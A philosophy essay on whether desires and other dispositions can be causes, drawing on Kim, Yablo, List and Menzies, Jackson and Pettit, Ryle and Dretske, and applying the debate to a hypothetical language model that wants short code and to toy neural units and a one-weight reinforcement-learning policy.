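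The scale is a better example than the bull. If a blue cape would have left the bull calm, being colored is not enough to provoke it, so not every property in the first list can be a cause. A package that weighs 21 pounds must also weigh less than 30 pounds, but its weighing less than 30 pounds did not tip the scale. So we still need a way to tell which of the properties that accompany a cause are also causes. But McKitrick seems to be right that a property is not ruled out as a cause just because it follows from another property that is one. This matters for X, because anything that has X's weights and runs the way X does must also have X's inclination to recommend short code.

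Defenders of the exclusion principle worry that if both properties are causes, nearly every effect will be overdetermined, meaning that it has two full causes, as when two stones hit a window together and each is enough to break it. Kim thought overdetermination would take a conspiracy or a coincidence, so it could hardly happen every time someone acted on a desire.

Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, replies that overdetermination is routine. When a big rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough on its own. Forces inside the rock hold the halves together, so it is no coincidence that both hit the window. He suggests that laws of nature might tie a person's mental and physical properties together in a similar way.

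Some philosophers say that when two vandals' rocks hit a window together, the two throws jointly cause it to break, but neither throw is a cause by itself. If they were right, overdetermination would not show that a desire by itself can cause an action, since only the desire and the brain state together would cause it. Schaffer argues that each throw does everything we expect of a cause. Someone who knew about only one of the throws could predict that the window would break. If one vandal had thrown his rock faster, the window would have broken sooner. And a judge would not excuse one vandal because another had thrown a rock too.

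However, the rock is an imperfect model of a desire. We could saw the rock in two and throw one half, but we could not make X's desire act without any weights. *Overdetermination and Elimination* uses the term "weak overdetermination" for cases where an effect has two distinct causes whose sufficiency is not independent, and argues that such cases are not obviously objectionable. They seem less extravagant than two rocks, because once we have built and run a network with X's weights, we do not have to add a desire for short code. For the same reason, some people suspect that the desire does nothing.

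In another argument against overdetermination, Kim imagined a world as much like ours as possible except that the physical cause is missing. If the mental cause were sufficient, he argued, it would produce the physical effect there without any physical cause, which no physicalist could accept.

Block replies that the nearest such world may contain a slightly different physical cause. Suppose Cain strangled Abel. If they had spent ten years eating the same kinds of food made of different molecules, their bodies would have consisted mostly of different molecules, but Cain would still have strangled Abel and Abel would still have died. Similarly, the network most like X without exactly X's weights might differ from X only in the last decimal place of one weight. It would almost certainly still want short code, and its own weights would still cause it to recommend the deletion.

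### Causes that fit their effects

If X would have made the same recommendation with slightly different weights, perhaps its exact weights are too specific to be the cause. Stephen Yablo argues in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* that causes should be proportional to their effects. Roughly, a cause should include enough to bring about the effect and nothing unnecessary.

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon called Sophie who has learned to peck only at red targets. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he holds that the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused her to peck, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

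Yablo makes this more precise with the idea of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. The target's being red screens off its being scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. Yablo thinks of being red as part of being scarlet, since anything scarlet is red and something more. His principle is that a cause must screen off anything it is part of, and that none of its parts may screen it off.

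Yablo suggests that mental states are parts of brain states in this sense. If someone with a headache would still have winced had the underlying brain state been somewhat different, the headache is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is. He also borrows Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different brain states would count as wanting to get onto that roof, and Quine thought no manageable anatomical description could cover them all, even if we knew all about cats. If Quine was right, we need to mention the desire in order to describe what the jump depended on.

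Other philosophers doubt that a desire is related to a brain state as red is related to scarlet. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that Yablo's solution fails even if mental states are dispositions. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that the relation meets none of the three conditions it would have to meet. One condition is that a property cannot be a specific form of two different general properties. X's weights would violate this if having them were a specific way of both wanting short code and being good at arithmetic.

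List and Menzies avoid this dispute with their two conditions for difference-making. In one of their examples, a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more but not at lower doses. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking more than 50 is not specific enough, because a patient who takes 100 does not recover, and taking exactly 150 is too specific, because a patient who takes 200 also recovers.

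They also discuss an experiment Woodward had used in the same debate. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded the firing of neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From these recordings, a computer program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. The recordings were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. If a monkey would have reached for the same target given another sequence with the same average, then the exact sequence did not make the difference to which target it reached for, but its intention may have.

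*Experiments on Causal Exclusion* uses the name "conciliationists" for philosophers who hold that a mental property and its physical basis both cause the effect. List and Menzies take the more radical view that the mental property sometimes excludes its basis as a cause. This happens when the effect would have been the same if the mental property had rested on a different basis. When the details of the basis do matter to the effect, both properties can make a difference.

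### A unit with two weights

To work through these cases, suppose a unit in a very small network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and picks option A when its two weights add up to more than 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.7 and 0.5, the sum is 1.2, so it picks A. With weights of 0.4 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8, so it does not.

Suppose the actual weights are 0.6 and 0.6. Several of the unit's properties might seem to explain why it picked A:

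| Property | If present, does the unit always pick A? | If absent, does the unit never pick A? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are exactly 0.6 and 0.6 | Yes | No, it picks A at 0.7 and 0.5 |
| Weights add up to exactly 1.2 | Yes | No, it picks A at 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Weights add up to more than 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Both weights are above 0.3 | No, it does not pick A at 0.4 and 0.4 | No, it picks A at 0.9 and 0.2 |

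Only the third property meets both conditions. It also screens off the exact weights in Yablo's sense, since the unit would still have picked A if the sum had exceeded 1 with different weights. So this coarser property, rather than the exact weights, is proportional to the choice.

In the table, we compared the unit with versions of itself that could have any weights. Suppose instead that an engineer has saved only two versions, one with weights of 0.6 and 0.6 and one with weights of 0.4 and 0.4, and a switch selects between them. If we compare only these two, the exact weights also meet both conditions. The exact weights and the coarser property then both make a difference, and neither excludes the other.

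If she saves a third version with weights of −0.5 and −0.5, we can also get exclusion in the direction that Kim had in mind. The exact weights of 0.6 and 0.6 still make the difference among the three versions, but the coarser property of having two positive weights does not, because the unit with weights of 0.4 and 0.4 has it too and does not pick A. List and Menzies conclude that whether lower-level and higher-level causes exclude each other depends on the particular system, so we cannot settle it just by thinking about what "cause" means.

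For most trained networks, it seems more appropriate to compare the network with many slightly different sets of weights than with two saved versions. Training adjusts weights by small amounts. Engineers also often round weights to fewer digits to save memory, and the model usually behaves much as before.

Proportionality also depends on how we describe the effect. Knowing that the weights add up to more than 1 doesn't explain why the unit's sum was exactly 1.2. List and Menzies set chancy causes aside, so to apply their conditions to X, we could treat a high probability of recommending the deletion as the effect. X's desire might be proportional to that effect, but it would not be proportional to a probability of exactly 83.2%, which might depend on fine details of the weights.

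### Is the winner a disposition?

The property that counted as the cause in the example was having weights that add up to more than 1. We can describe that property without mentioning option A, but the unit's disposition is its tendency to pick A when both inputs are 1. So Prior, Pargetter and Jackson could accept everything in the example and still maintain that dispositions are impotent. Their definition of a basis doesn't require it to be a list of exact weights, so they could say that we have only found a better description of the basis.

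The two properties always go together in units of this design, but not in every machine. Another unit might pick A only when its weights add up to more than 2, and a third machine might have no weights and look up the answer in a list. If we count these machines as relevantly similar, having weights that add up to more than 1 no longer meets the second condition, since the third machine lacks that property and can still pick A. The disposition still meets both conditions, so we can favor it over the weight property by widening the comparison.

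But this standard is too easy to meet. For almost any effect, we could define the property of being such as to produce that effect in those circumstances, and that property would fit the effect perfectly. If fitting the effect were enough to make a property a cause, we would never need to investigate whether a disposition like this was one.

Desires are less trivial because they are dispositions to do many things in many situations, so a desire can fail the test. Suppose the unit's weights are 1.2 and 1.2. It has a broad disposition to pick A whenever one input is 1 and the other is 0 or 1. On one occasion both inputs are 1, and it picks A. With weights of 0.6 and 0.6, it would still have picked A on this occasion, but it would have lacked the broad disposition, because a single input of 1 would have given a sum of only 0.6. So the broad disposition is not proportional to this choice, although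 the narrower disposition to pick A when both inputs are 1 is.

X's desire for short code is also a broad disposition. If a small change to the weights could remove most of it while leaving X just as likely to recommend this particular deletion, the desire may not have made a difference to the recommendation. If any change that removed the desire would also have removed the recommendation, the desire meets the second condition. So whether X's desire was a cause in this sense is partly an empirical question about networks similar to X.

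### Can anyone intervene on a desire?

We would normally test whether a desire makes a difference by changing it and seeing what happens. Woodward's original interventionist theory requires us to change the suspected cause while holding fixed anything else that might affect the outcome by another route. Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that nobody can change a mental property in this way.

To test whether the sum's exceeding 1 causes the unit to pick A, we would have to bring the sum below 1 while keeping both weights at 0.6, which is impossible. If we change one of the weights, that change might affect the output in its own right. The same problem arises with desires, since we cannot change what someone wants while keeping her brain exactly the same. Baumgartner concluded that interventionism, as Woodward had stated it, gives nonreductive physicalists no defense against Kim.

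Woodward answered that we should hold other factors fixed only if they can vary independently of the suspected cause. Someone testing a drug should control for diet, because diet might affect recovery and patients can take the drug on any diet. But nobody can change a man's weight while keeping the weight of every part of him the same, and we still accept that his weight can break a chair. Woodward revised his theory so that an intervention on a property may also change whatever that property supervenes on.

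Baumgartner replied that, on the revised theory, no experiment could distinguish a mental property that causes behavior from one that merely accompanies the real cause. This seems right if the question is whether the sum produces anything beyond what the weights produce. But experiments can still show that the unit's choice depends on whether the sum is above 1, not on the exact weights. The unit still picks A if we change the weights but keep the sum above 1, and its choice changes if we bring the sum to 1 or below.

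Much of this disagreement is about what causation is. Kim thought of a cause as something that produces its effect, whereas Woodward, List and Menzies think of it as something that makes a difference. On Kim's view, the exclusion principle is plausible if only one property can do the work of producing an effect. Yates (2012), in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*, argues that on a broadly Humean view of causation, an instance of a property can cause an effect without that property doing any causal work.

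Comparing causation to work may be misleading, however. The comparison suggests that if the brain state and the desire each did all the work, there would be twice as much work as the effect needed. Block objects that we cannot add up work in this way if causation depends on causal laws and there are causal laws at several levels. One law could connect desires with actions, and another could connect brain states with movements.

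### Do causal powers drain away?

Block also argues that Kim's argument, if it worked, would exclude far more than desires from being causes. If a brain state excludes a desire because the desire supervenes on it, then the state of the brain's molecules should exclude the brain state, and the state of the particles in those molecules should exclude the state of the molecules. Only the most basic properties in physics would then have causal powers.

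There may be no most basic properties. Block notes that many physicists do not expect the current list of elementary particles to be final, and these particles might be made of smaller things, without end. Under the exclusion principle, every level would then lose its causal powers to the level below, and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, because physicists have not settled whether there is a bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. Since this is absurd, Block rejects the exclusion principle.

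Kim replied that Block had confused orders with levels. A second-order property and the first-order property behind it belong to the same object. For example, a pill's tendency to cause sleep and its containing a certain chemical are both properties of the pill. The pill's molecules are at a lower level, and they are different objects from the pill. A whole object can have causal powers that its parts lack, as when a heavy stone cracks a table that none of its particles could crack alone. So if first-order properties exclude second-order ones, causal power remains with the whole object and does not pass down to its parts.

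Block points out that his version of the argument relies only on supervenience, not on orders, and the properties of a stone supervene on its particles and their arrangement. Kim later added that a property of a whole can be identical to its having parts of certain kinds in a certain arrangement, so there is only one property and nothing to exclude. This works fairly well for the stone's mass but less well for properties that very different arrangements can realize, since multiple realization again makes identity hard to defend.

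The distinction between orders and levels does not protect the weights of a neural network, either. A typical memory chip stores a weight of 0.6 as a row of ones and zeros, each recorded by the amount of charge in a tiny component. In another number format, different charges would represent the same weight, and a magnetic disk would record it using magnetization instead of charge. So having a weight of 0.6 looks like a second-order property, the property of having some physical state or other that makes the machine multiply by 0.6.

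The weights and the charges belong to the same hardware, so Kim's distinction gives us no reason to exempt them from the exclusion principle. The charges, together with the rest of the machine, are enough to produce the output. So if X's weights exclude its desire as a cause of the output, the charges exclude the weights in the same way.

An engineer who says that X's desire does nothing because the weights are sufficient to produce the behavior would therefore have to say that only the charges are causes. Then the weights she adjusts every day would have no effect on what the model does. She would also have to accept that some dispositions are causes if charge is a bare disposition, which has no separate basis to exclude it as a cause. McKitrick quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "science finds only dispositional properties all the way down", and electric charge seems to be a good example.

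Proportionality gives a more sensible result. The exact charge in a component usually does not matter, as long as the chip reads it correctly as a one or a zero. The exact ones and zeros do not matter much, because another number format could give nearly the same weight. In the small unit, the exact weights do not matter as long as they add up to more than 1. If we accept this reasoning when it favors weights over charges, we have no general reason to reject it when it favors a desire over weights.

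Even so, the case for calling a desire a cause is weaker than the case for calling a weight one. Engineers designed the chip so that its charges would represent numbers, and they can read one weight and change it without changing the others. Nobody designed X's weights to represent a desire for short code, and that desire may depend on weights that X also uses for arithmetic and grammar. So someone could reject the exclusion principle, accept that weights are causes, and still doubt that "wants short code" refers to a single property of X that could be a cause.

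## Is "it did that because it wanted to" an empty explanation?

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree has to explain why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that opium has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to bring on sleep, and his examiners applaud. The joke is that he has only repeated the question. If model X's desire for short code is just its disposition to recommend short code, then explaining one of those recommendations by the desire may be the same mistake.

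This worry would remain even if the exclusion principle were false and an effect could have two full causes. Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, observes that it would still sound wrong to offer "the property that causes wincing causes wincing" as a law of nature. He thinks people run several complaints together here. They may object that the property is connected to its effect by definition, that the connection is necessary, or that the explanation is vacuous, and these complaints need different answers.

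### From definition to causation

McKitrick calls the complaint about definition the Analyticity Argument. A sentence is analytic if anyone who understands it can tell that it is true, and "fragile things tend to break when struck" is roughly of this kind. The version she finds in Block's 1990 paper goes like this:

1. A disposition is relevant to explaining its manifestation.
2. The definition of the disposition accounts for this relevance.
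3. So we have no reason to think that the disposition also causes its manifestation.

Block's example is a dormitive pill. It follows from the meaning of "dormitive" that someone who takes the pill will sleep, so Block asks why we should suppose that a law of nature also connects dormitivity with sleep. He concludes only that the definition removes our reason for believing in a causal connection, not that it rules one out.

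The definition of a desire is more complicated, because it has to mention beliefs. In *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, Sayre-McCord (1989) describes Isolde, who slips out of her room unnoticed. She wanted to see her beloved alone more than she wanted anything that conflicted with this, and she believed that slipping out was the best way to do it. Suppose she had stayed in her room, although nothing stopped her and she had not changed her plans or forgotten the time. Sayre-McCord thinks we would conclude that we had been wrong about what she wanted or believed. He considers this the best argument that desires and actions are conceptually connected. The argument applies only to a person's strongest desire on a given occasion, so a guest who wants to leave a dull party but stays out of politeness is not a counterexample.

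McKitrick's main reply to the Analyticity Argument is that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is also true by definition, but nobody concludes that the cause of the fire did not cause it. By definition, sunburn comes from the sun and a lethal injection kills. Causation holds between things in the world, whatever we call them, and we often name things after causal connections we have already discovered.

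The same example counts against a stricter test of causal efficacy, which requires that a set of causes guarantee the effect only when combined with the laws of nature. Fragility would fail this test, because a thing's being fragile and struck already implies that it breaks, other things being equal. But "the property that caused the fire" would fail too, so the test is too strict.

Bradley goes further and argues that if "dormitivity" means "a property that causes sleep", then anything the word refers to does cause sleep, so the definition supplies the reason that Block could not find. This is right if the word refers to the chemical property that puts people to sleep. But Block defined a dormitive pill as one with some property that guarantees sleep if someone takes it. On that definition, something about the pill causes sleep, but the cause may be only the pill's chemistry, and not the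 further property of having some such chemistry. Bradley thinks the simpler definition is just as good, but the impotence thesis depends on this distinction, so the distinction seems to matter a good deal.

McKitrick's reply therefore shows that a desire could cause an action even though a definition connects the two, but not that it does. Donald Davidson also argued that definitions connect descriptions while causes connect events. Sayre-McCord points out that this argument, like instance identity, leaves open whether Isolde's desire caused her to leave because it was a desire.

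It is also odd that we seem able to know a law of psychology without studying anyone. Bradley explains this using Rudolf Carnap's method of dividing a theory into a part that is true by definition and a part that is not. "If X wants short code, it tends to recommend short code" is true by definition, at least roughly, but we have to examine X to find out whether it has a state that works like that.

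### Must a cause be separable from its effect?

Jackson's argument is about necessity rather than definition. His version of Hume's principle holds that what something causes is never essential to it. Lethal injections are consistent with this principle. An injection has to cause a death to be correctly called lethal, but the substance in the syringe might have been harmless if the laws of nature had been different. Jackson thinks fragility is unlike the substance because, in every possible situation, a fragile thing has some property that would make it break in that situation. So if fragility itself caused breaking, it would have a causal power essentially, which Hume's principle forbids.

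McKitrick finds a gap in this argument. The definition of fragility implies that every fragile thing has some property that causes it to break when struck, but not that this property is always fragility itself. Fragility might cause the breaking in one object, while a different property causes it in another fragile object. Its causal power would then be contingent, as Hume's principle requires. The logic seems correct, but someone who believes that fragility is a cause would still want to know why it causes the breaking in one glass and not in another.

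She also doubts Hume's principle. Negative charge makes the particles that have it repel each other. If the principle is true, there could be negatively charged particles with no tendency to repel each other, and it is not obvious that their property would still be negative charge. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker rejects the principle. He holds that a property's contribution to the causal powers of the things that have it makes it the property it is.

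Someone who thinks that pain is by nature the property that causes wincing has to agree with Shoemaker, at least about pain. Bradley accepts this but argues that it commits them to less than it seems to, because there could still be worlds without pain, and the basic laws of physics could still have been different. Sayre-McCord likewise holds that Hume's principle does not apply to things we define by what they do.

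So neither argument shows that desires cannot cause behavior. Anyone who already doubts that a second-order property can cause anything will still doubt it, but for reasons other than these two arguments.

### What "because it was fragile" tells us

Jackson denies that fragility causes glasses to break, but he still sees a point in mentioning it. In a passage that McKitrick quotes, he says we learn from the explanation that the breaking was due to the nature of the glass and not to a peculiarity in the way something struck it.

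Suppose a guest taps a glass with a spoon to get everyone's attention, and the glass shatters. Her host may wonder whether she hit it too hard. Saying that the glass was fragile answers his question, because it implies that other light taps would have broken it too, and that a sturdier glass would have survived her tap.

An explanation of this kind can also be false, even when the thing was struck and did break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish broke when struck, but not because it was fragile. If "because it was fragile" meant only that the dish broke after being struck, it would be true here.

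Bradley makes the same point about wincing. If someone winced because he was in pain, he did not wince because a wizard had cast a spell on him or because a scientist who controlled his muscles had pressed a button. Nor was the wince a freak firing of his nerves, since pain routinely makes people wince. Bradley concedes that a full explanation would describe the mechanism. But if we know he winced because of pain, we at least know to look for the mechanism inside him.

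This helps explain what is wrong with the answer in Molière. Whether such an explanation is empty depends on what the people who asked for it already knew. The examiners asked why opium puts people to sleep, so they already knew that it did, and the candidate told them nothing more. But if a patient falls asleep at the dinner table and his family wonders whether to blame the wine, the late hour or his new medicine, a doctor who says the medicine is dormitive tells them something useful, even if he has no idea how it works.

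### Program explanation

In 1990, Jackson and Philip Pettit developed this idea into a general account of how a property can explain an effect without producing it. In one of their examples, someone boils water in a closed flask and the flask cracks.

Certain molecules cracked the flask by hitting the glass at one spot hard enough to break the bonds there. The water's temperature was not an additional impact on the glass. It depends on the average energy of all the molecules, most of which were nowhere near the crack. But at that temperature, it was almost certain that some molecules would hit the glass hard enough to crack it. If the molecules that cracked it had been elsewhere, others would have done so instead.

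Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking. They are comparing it to a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen, although the machinery alone makes them happen. A program explanation mentions a property that ensures that some other property is present, and only that other property produces the effect.

Fragility is easy to treat in this way, since a fragile glass must have some structure that makes it break. If X desires short code, X must similarly have one of the many configurations of weights that favor short code in a wide range of conversations. When a user asks for help with a program, that configuration makes X likely to recommend deleting a function. From the desire, we learn what kind of configuration X has, and that any other configuration of that kind would probably have led to a similar recommendation.

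X's desire for short code ensures only that something in X favors the recommendation, other things being equal, because another desire, such as a desire not to break the user's program, can mask it. The desire also differs from the temperature in that physics explains why boiling water contains fast molecules, whereas the definition of the desire guarantees suitable weights.

A program explanation can be better than a more detailed one. Bradley gives the example of a conductor who was irritated because someone coughed. Bob was the one who coughed, but unless the conductor particularly dislikes Bob, "someone coughed" is the better explanation because it leaves out a detail that made no difference. In the same way, we would not learn from a complete list of X's weights that model Y would have recommended the same thing.

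Critics can complain that Jackson and Pettit let dispositions explain behavior but deny them causal power. McKitrick would find it odd, "if not disconcerting", if properties such as cowardice or wanting water had explanatory power but no causal power. She thinks we mention them because we believe they make a difference to what happens. She also shows that a property can be worth mentioning merely because it helps us identify the cause. Suppose Johnny owns a white baseball and a yellow foam ball, and somebody's window breaks. If we know about the two balls, "he threw the white one" explains the damage, though the ball's color didn't help break the window.

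A desire is a better candidate for an explanation than the color of the ball. A white ball need not be hard, since Johnny could easily paint the foam one white. But any model that desires short code must have something in it that favors short code. The complaint is still partly correct, because Jackson and Pettit deny that the programming property produces the effect. On their account, the desire itself does not produce the recommendation.

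The temperature of the water is in the same position as the desire. So are a network's weights, if they relate to the charges in a memory chip as the desire relates to the weights. Someone who is content to say that the heat cracked the flask has little reason to demand more before saying that a desire caused behavior. Jackson and Pettit may also have conceded too much. On a difference-making view of causation, the temperature may count as a cause after all, because the flask would not have cracked if the water had stayed cold.

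### Explaining without naming a cause

Gilbert Ryle would not have been troubled by the impotence thesis. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he distinguished two ways of explaining why a glass broke. We can cite the event that caused the breaking, such as a stone hitting the glass. Or we can say that the glass was brittle, which on Ryle's view means that it would break if something hit it, and does not refer to an event. Ryle thought that motives explain actions in the second way. If a man boasts to a stranger out of vanity, he is taking a chance to win admiration, as he does whenever he sees one, and no earlier episode of vanity caused the boast.

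Ryle was probably right that a standing desire is not an event. But most people who call desires causes can accept this, since a lasting condition can also help cause something, as an icy road helps cause a crash.

The usual view today is closer to this than to Ryle's. Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, describes it as the view that desires explain actions just as other dispositions explain their manifestations, and therefore explain them causally. She questions whether desires are enough like fragility for this to follow. A glass can be fragile without ever having broken or cracked, but she argues that we can attribute a desire to a person only if it has already shown itself in some way, even if only in that person's thoughts or feelings.

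Neural networks provide an unusual test of this contrast. Engineers sometimes make a new model by averaging the weights of two trained ones. Suppose they save the result without running it. The new model already has definite dispositions. But if a desire exists only once it has shown itself, the model has no desires yet. It might acquire some the first time it runs, even though its weights would stay the same, which would be strange. It seems more natural to say that the model may already have desires and that we lack the usual evidence of them. But someone who agrees with Alvarez could answer that this only shows how misleading it is to think of desires as being like fragility.

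Some of Ryle's later defenders, such as Julia Tanney, reject the picture of the mind as a system of inner states that cause behavior. On their view, explaining an action by a desire puts the action in a context that makes sense of it. If a man at an auction raises his hand and someone tells us that he wants the clock, we learn that he is bidding and not waving to a friend. G. H. von Wright similarly held that behavior is intentional because we, or the agent, see it in a context of aims and beliefs.

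Sayre-McCord objects that such a context is too easy to supply. We could say that rocks want to make people happy and believe the best way to do this is to lie still and let people push them around. He also uses William Lycan's example of the Tin Foil Man, a hollow figure that someone moves about with magnets from a rooftop. The figure's movements could be as complicated as we like and fit a coherent story about what he wants, but he wants nothing.

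The rock is a fairly easy case for Ryle. If it wanted to make people happy, it ought to roll away when that would make them happier, and it does not. The Tin Foil Man is harder, because a skilled operator could make him do whatever someone with a given desire would do. The problem with his case resembles the problem with the styrofoam dish. If we say that he walked to the door because he wanted to leave, we imply that the walk was due to something about him, when it was due to someone on the roof.

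So an explanation by desire seems to give some information about causes even if, as Ryle thought, it does not name one. In giving such an explanation, we claim that the behavior came from the agent's own condition, and that claim can be false however well the explanation fits the behavior. Tanney may still be right that the explanation also identifies the kind of action.

### Two explanations of one recommendation

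Suppose X looks at a user's program and recommends deleting a function and pasting its contents wherever the program uses it. Someone asks why X recommended this and is told that X wanted to. If the only evidence for this want is the recommendation itself, the answer is nearly worthless. Jerry Fodor mocked a similar explanation, that people answer questions correctly because they have a universal question-answering device in their heads.

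The answer that X wants short code is more informative. Suppose the function takes up six lines, a heading and five lines of contents, and each call to it takes up one more. If the program calls the function once, the function and the call take up seven lines, and replacing them with the contents leaves five. If the program calls the function four times, keeping the function takes ten lines, and pasting in the contents four times takes twenty. A model that wants short code, and can work out which version is shorter, should recommend deleting the function in the first program and keeping it in the second, while a model that simply wants fewer functions should recommend deleting it in both.

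The two desires fit the original recommendation equally well, so we cannot choose between them by looking more closely at the recommendation. Sayre-McCord borrows a similar case from Daniel Dennett, about an art critic who praises his son's mediocre painting. The critic may really like the painting, perhaps because he loves his son, or he may be trying to sell it so that he will not have to support his son. We would learn more from seeing what the critic says about the painting once his son is rich.

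With a model, we can often run the comparison. We can give X the program with four calls, or repeat the original request many times to find out whether the recommendation was an unlikely output. If the user's instructions mention brevity, we can remove those instructions and see whether X still recommends the deletion. Any of these tests might show that X does not want short code, or that it does but would have recommended the deletion anyway.

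Both answers use the word "want," and on a dispositional view both attribute a disposition. The answer about short code is informative because the disposition extends well beyond the recommendation it explains, so X's behavior elsewhere can count against the answer. But it informs only someone who doesn't already know that X has this disposition. A user who has seen only this one recommendation learns something from "it wants short code." An engineer who has watched X shorten hundreds of programs, and asks why it has this habit, would learn no more from those words than the examiners learned about opium. She needs an explanation in terms of X's weights or the training that produced them.

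## Do desires explain how a system came to be wired as it is?

An engineer who asks why X keeps shortening programs wants to know how it came to have the habit, not what triggered the habit on one occasion. The philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of action on the difference between these two questions. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske 2004) illustrates the difference with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, because it comes first and the cursor's movement regularly follows. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, for example, changing the volume.

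A thermostat, to take another example, turns on the heater when the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature triggers this, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. It does so because someone wired it to the heater. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, adds that this person's movements were also a triggering cause, because they set off the process that left the thermostat connected to the heater. So the same event can be a triggering cause of one thing and a structuring cause of another.

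In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) describe a house whose garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. We could trace every step from the bending metal strip in the thermostat to the motor on the door and still not know why someone connected them. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

In the mouse example the structuring causes include the computer's present hardware, while in the thermostat example the structuring cause is something a person did in the past. A neural network's weights correspond to the hardware, and the training that produced them corresponds to the person's past action. Since the weights are already the basis of the network's dispositions, it is clearer to keep the term "structuring cause" for the training.

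### Reasons and recruitment

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske argues that behavior is a process and not just a movement. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but she has not done anything. She does something when a state inside her causes the movement. Dretske calls the inner state C and the movement M, and identifies the behavior with C's causing M.

On this view, "Why did she do that?" can mean either "What set off C?" or "Why does C lead to M rather than some other movement?" A neuroscientist could answer the first question in full, from the light reaching Bonnie's eye to her muscles contracting, but Dretske thinks reasons answer the second.

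*Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a duke who stands up when the queen enters. Her entrance triggers his belief that she is there, and the belief makes him stand. His reason for standing is supposed to explain why the belief has that effect. The article objects that Dretske conflates two meanings of "because" that Dutch expresses with different words. Dutch speakers can explain a thermostat's behavior with *doordat* but not *aangezien*, and the duke's with *aangezien* but not *doordat*. This shows that they distinguish acting on a consideration from merely reacting, but not that acting on a consideration involves no causation, which the objection needs.

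Dretske's theory of how an inner state becomes a reason starts with indication. A wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth, because rings that wide form in such years. According to Ludwig, Dretske officially requires that the probability of what a sign indicates be one, given the sign and certain fixed background conditions. Indication is very common, and most of it has nothing to do with minds.

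Lockery and Stich explain the next step with a rat in a box that has a light and a lever. Pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on. From the start, some state in the rat's brain occurs whenever the light is on, but that state does not make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on and gets food. After this happens enough times, the state begins to cause pressing. It would not have done so if the food had not depended on the light, so the state's indicating the light helps explain why it now causes pressing. In Dretske's terms, the rat's brain has recruited the state as a cause of the movement, and the state now has the function of indicating the light. Dretske counts the state as a simple belief.

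Lockery and Stich describe experiments that give this picture some biological support. The experiments were on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Researchers paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. The gill response to that neuron became stronger, but the response to another neuron, whose activity was not paired with the shock, did not. Learning strengthened an existing connection, much as training a neural network changes the size of existing weights.

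### What makes a reward rewarding

The rat would not have learned anything from getting food if it had not wanted food. In Dretske's theory, as Ludwig reports it, a pure desire for some outcome R is the tendency for a link to form between an inner state and a movement when the movement leads to R. Wanting food, then, is being in a state that makes food reinforcing. Pure desires exclude those that depend on other desires, such as wanting money in order to buy food.

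A desire in this sense is still a disposition to learn, whereas Stalnaker's is a disposition to act so as to bring R about. Its stimulus is getting R after doing something, and its manifestation is a stronger link. Dretske thinks desires also help produce action after learning. He says that a rat that has learned to press the bar will press it only if it is hungry. The belief-like state and the desire together produce the movement, just as a thermostat turns on the furnace only if the temperature it registers is below the one someone has set.

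It is debatable whether the same state does both jobs. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Butlin distinguishes desires from basic drives such as the drive for food, according to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople. If he is right, the state that makes food reinforcing for a hungry rat is a drive, distinct from the rat's desire for food.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx 2026) separates the two jobs in another way. In standard theories of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, the same number adjusts the learner and is what the learner tries to increase. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people and animals, the signal that adjusts the learner is only evidence about what is worth pursuing. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though no reward or punishment has followed. This seems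 right about people, and it means that we cannot infer what a creature wants just from what reinforces its behavior.

### A policy with one weight

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible act. We can imitate the rat with a policy that has a unit whose activation is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The unit has one outgoing weight, *w*. While the light is on, the chance of pressing is sigmoid(*w*), which is 1/(1 + e^−*w*). This function turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into one half.

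The weight starts at 0. Each press in the light earns a reward of 1, and not pressing earns nothing. After each trial, a training program multiplies together the learning rate, the reward, and one minus the chance of pressing, then adds the product to the weight. The learning rate is 1. Suppose the policy presses on each of its first two trials.

| | Weight | Chance of pressing in the light |
|---|---|---|
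| Before training | 0 | 0.50 |
| After the first rewarded press | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| After the second rewarded press | about 0.88 | 0.71 |

The first press adds 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 to the weight. The second adds 1 − 0.62, or about 0.38. If the policy had not pressed on one of these trials, the reward would have been 0 and the weight would have stayed the same.

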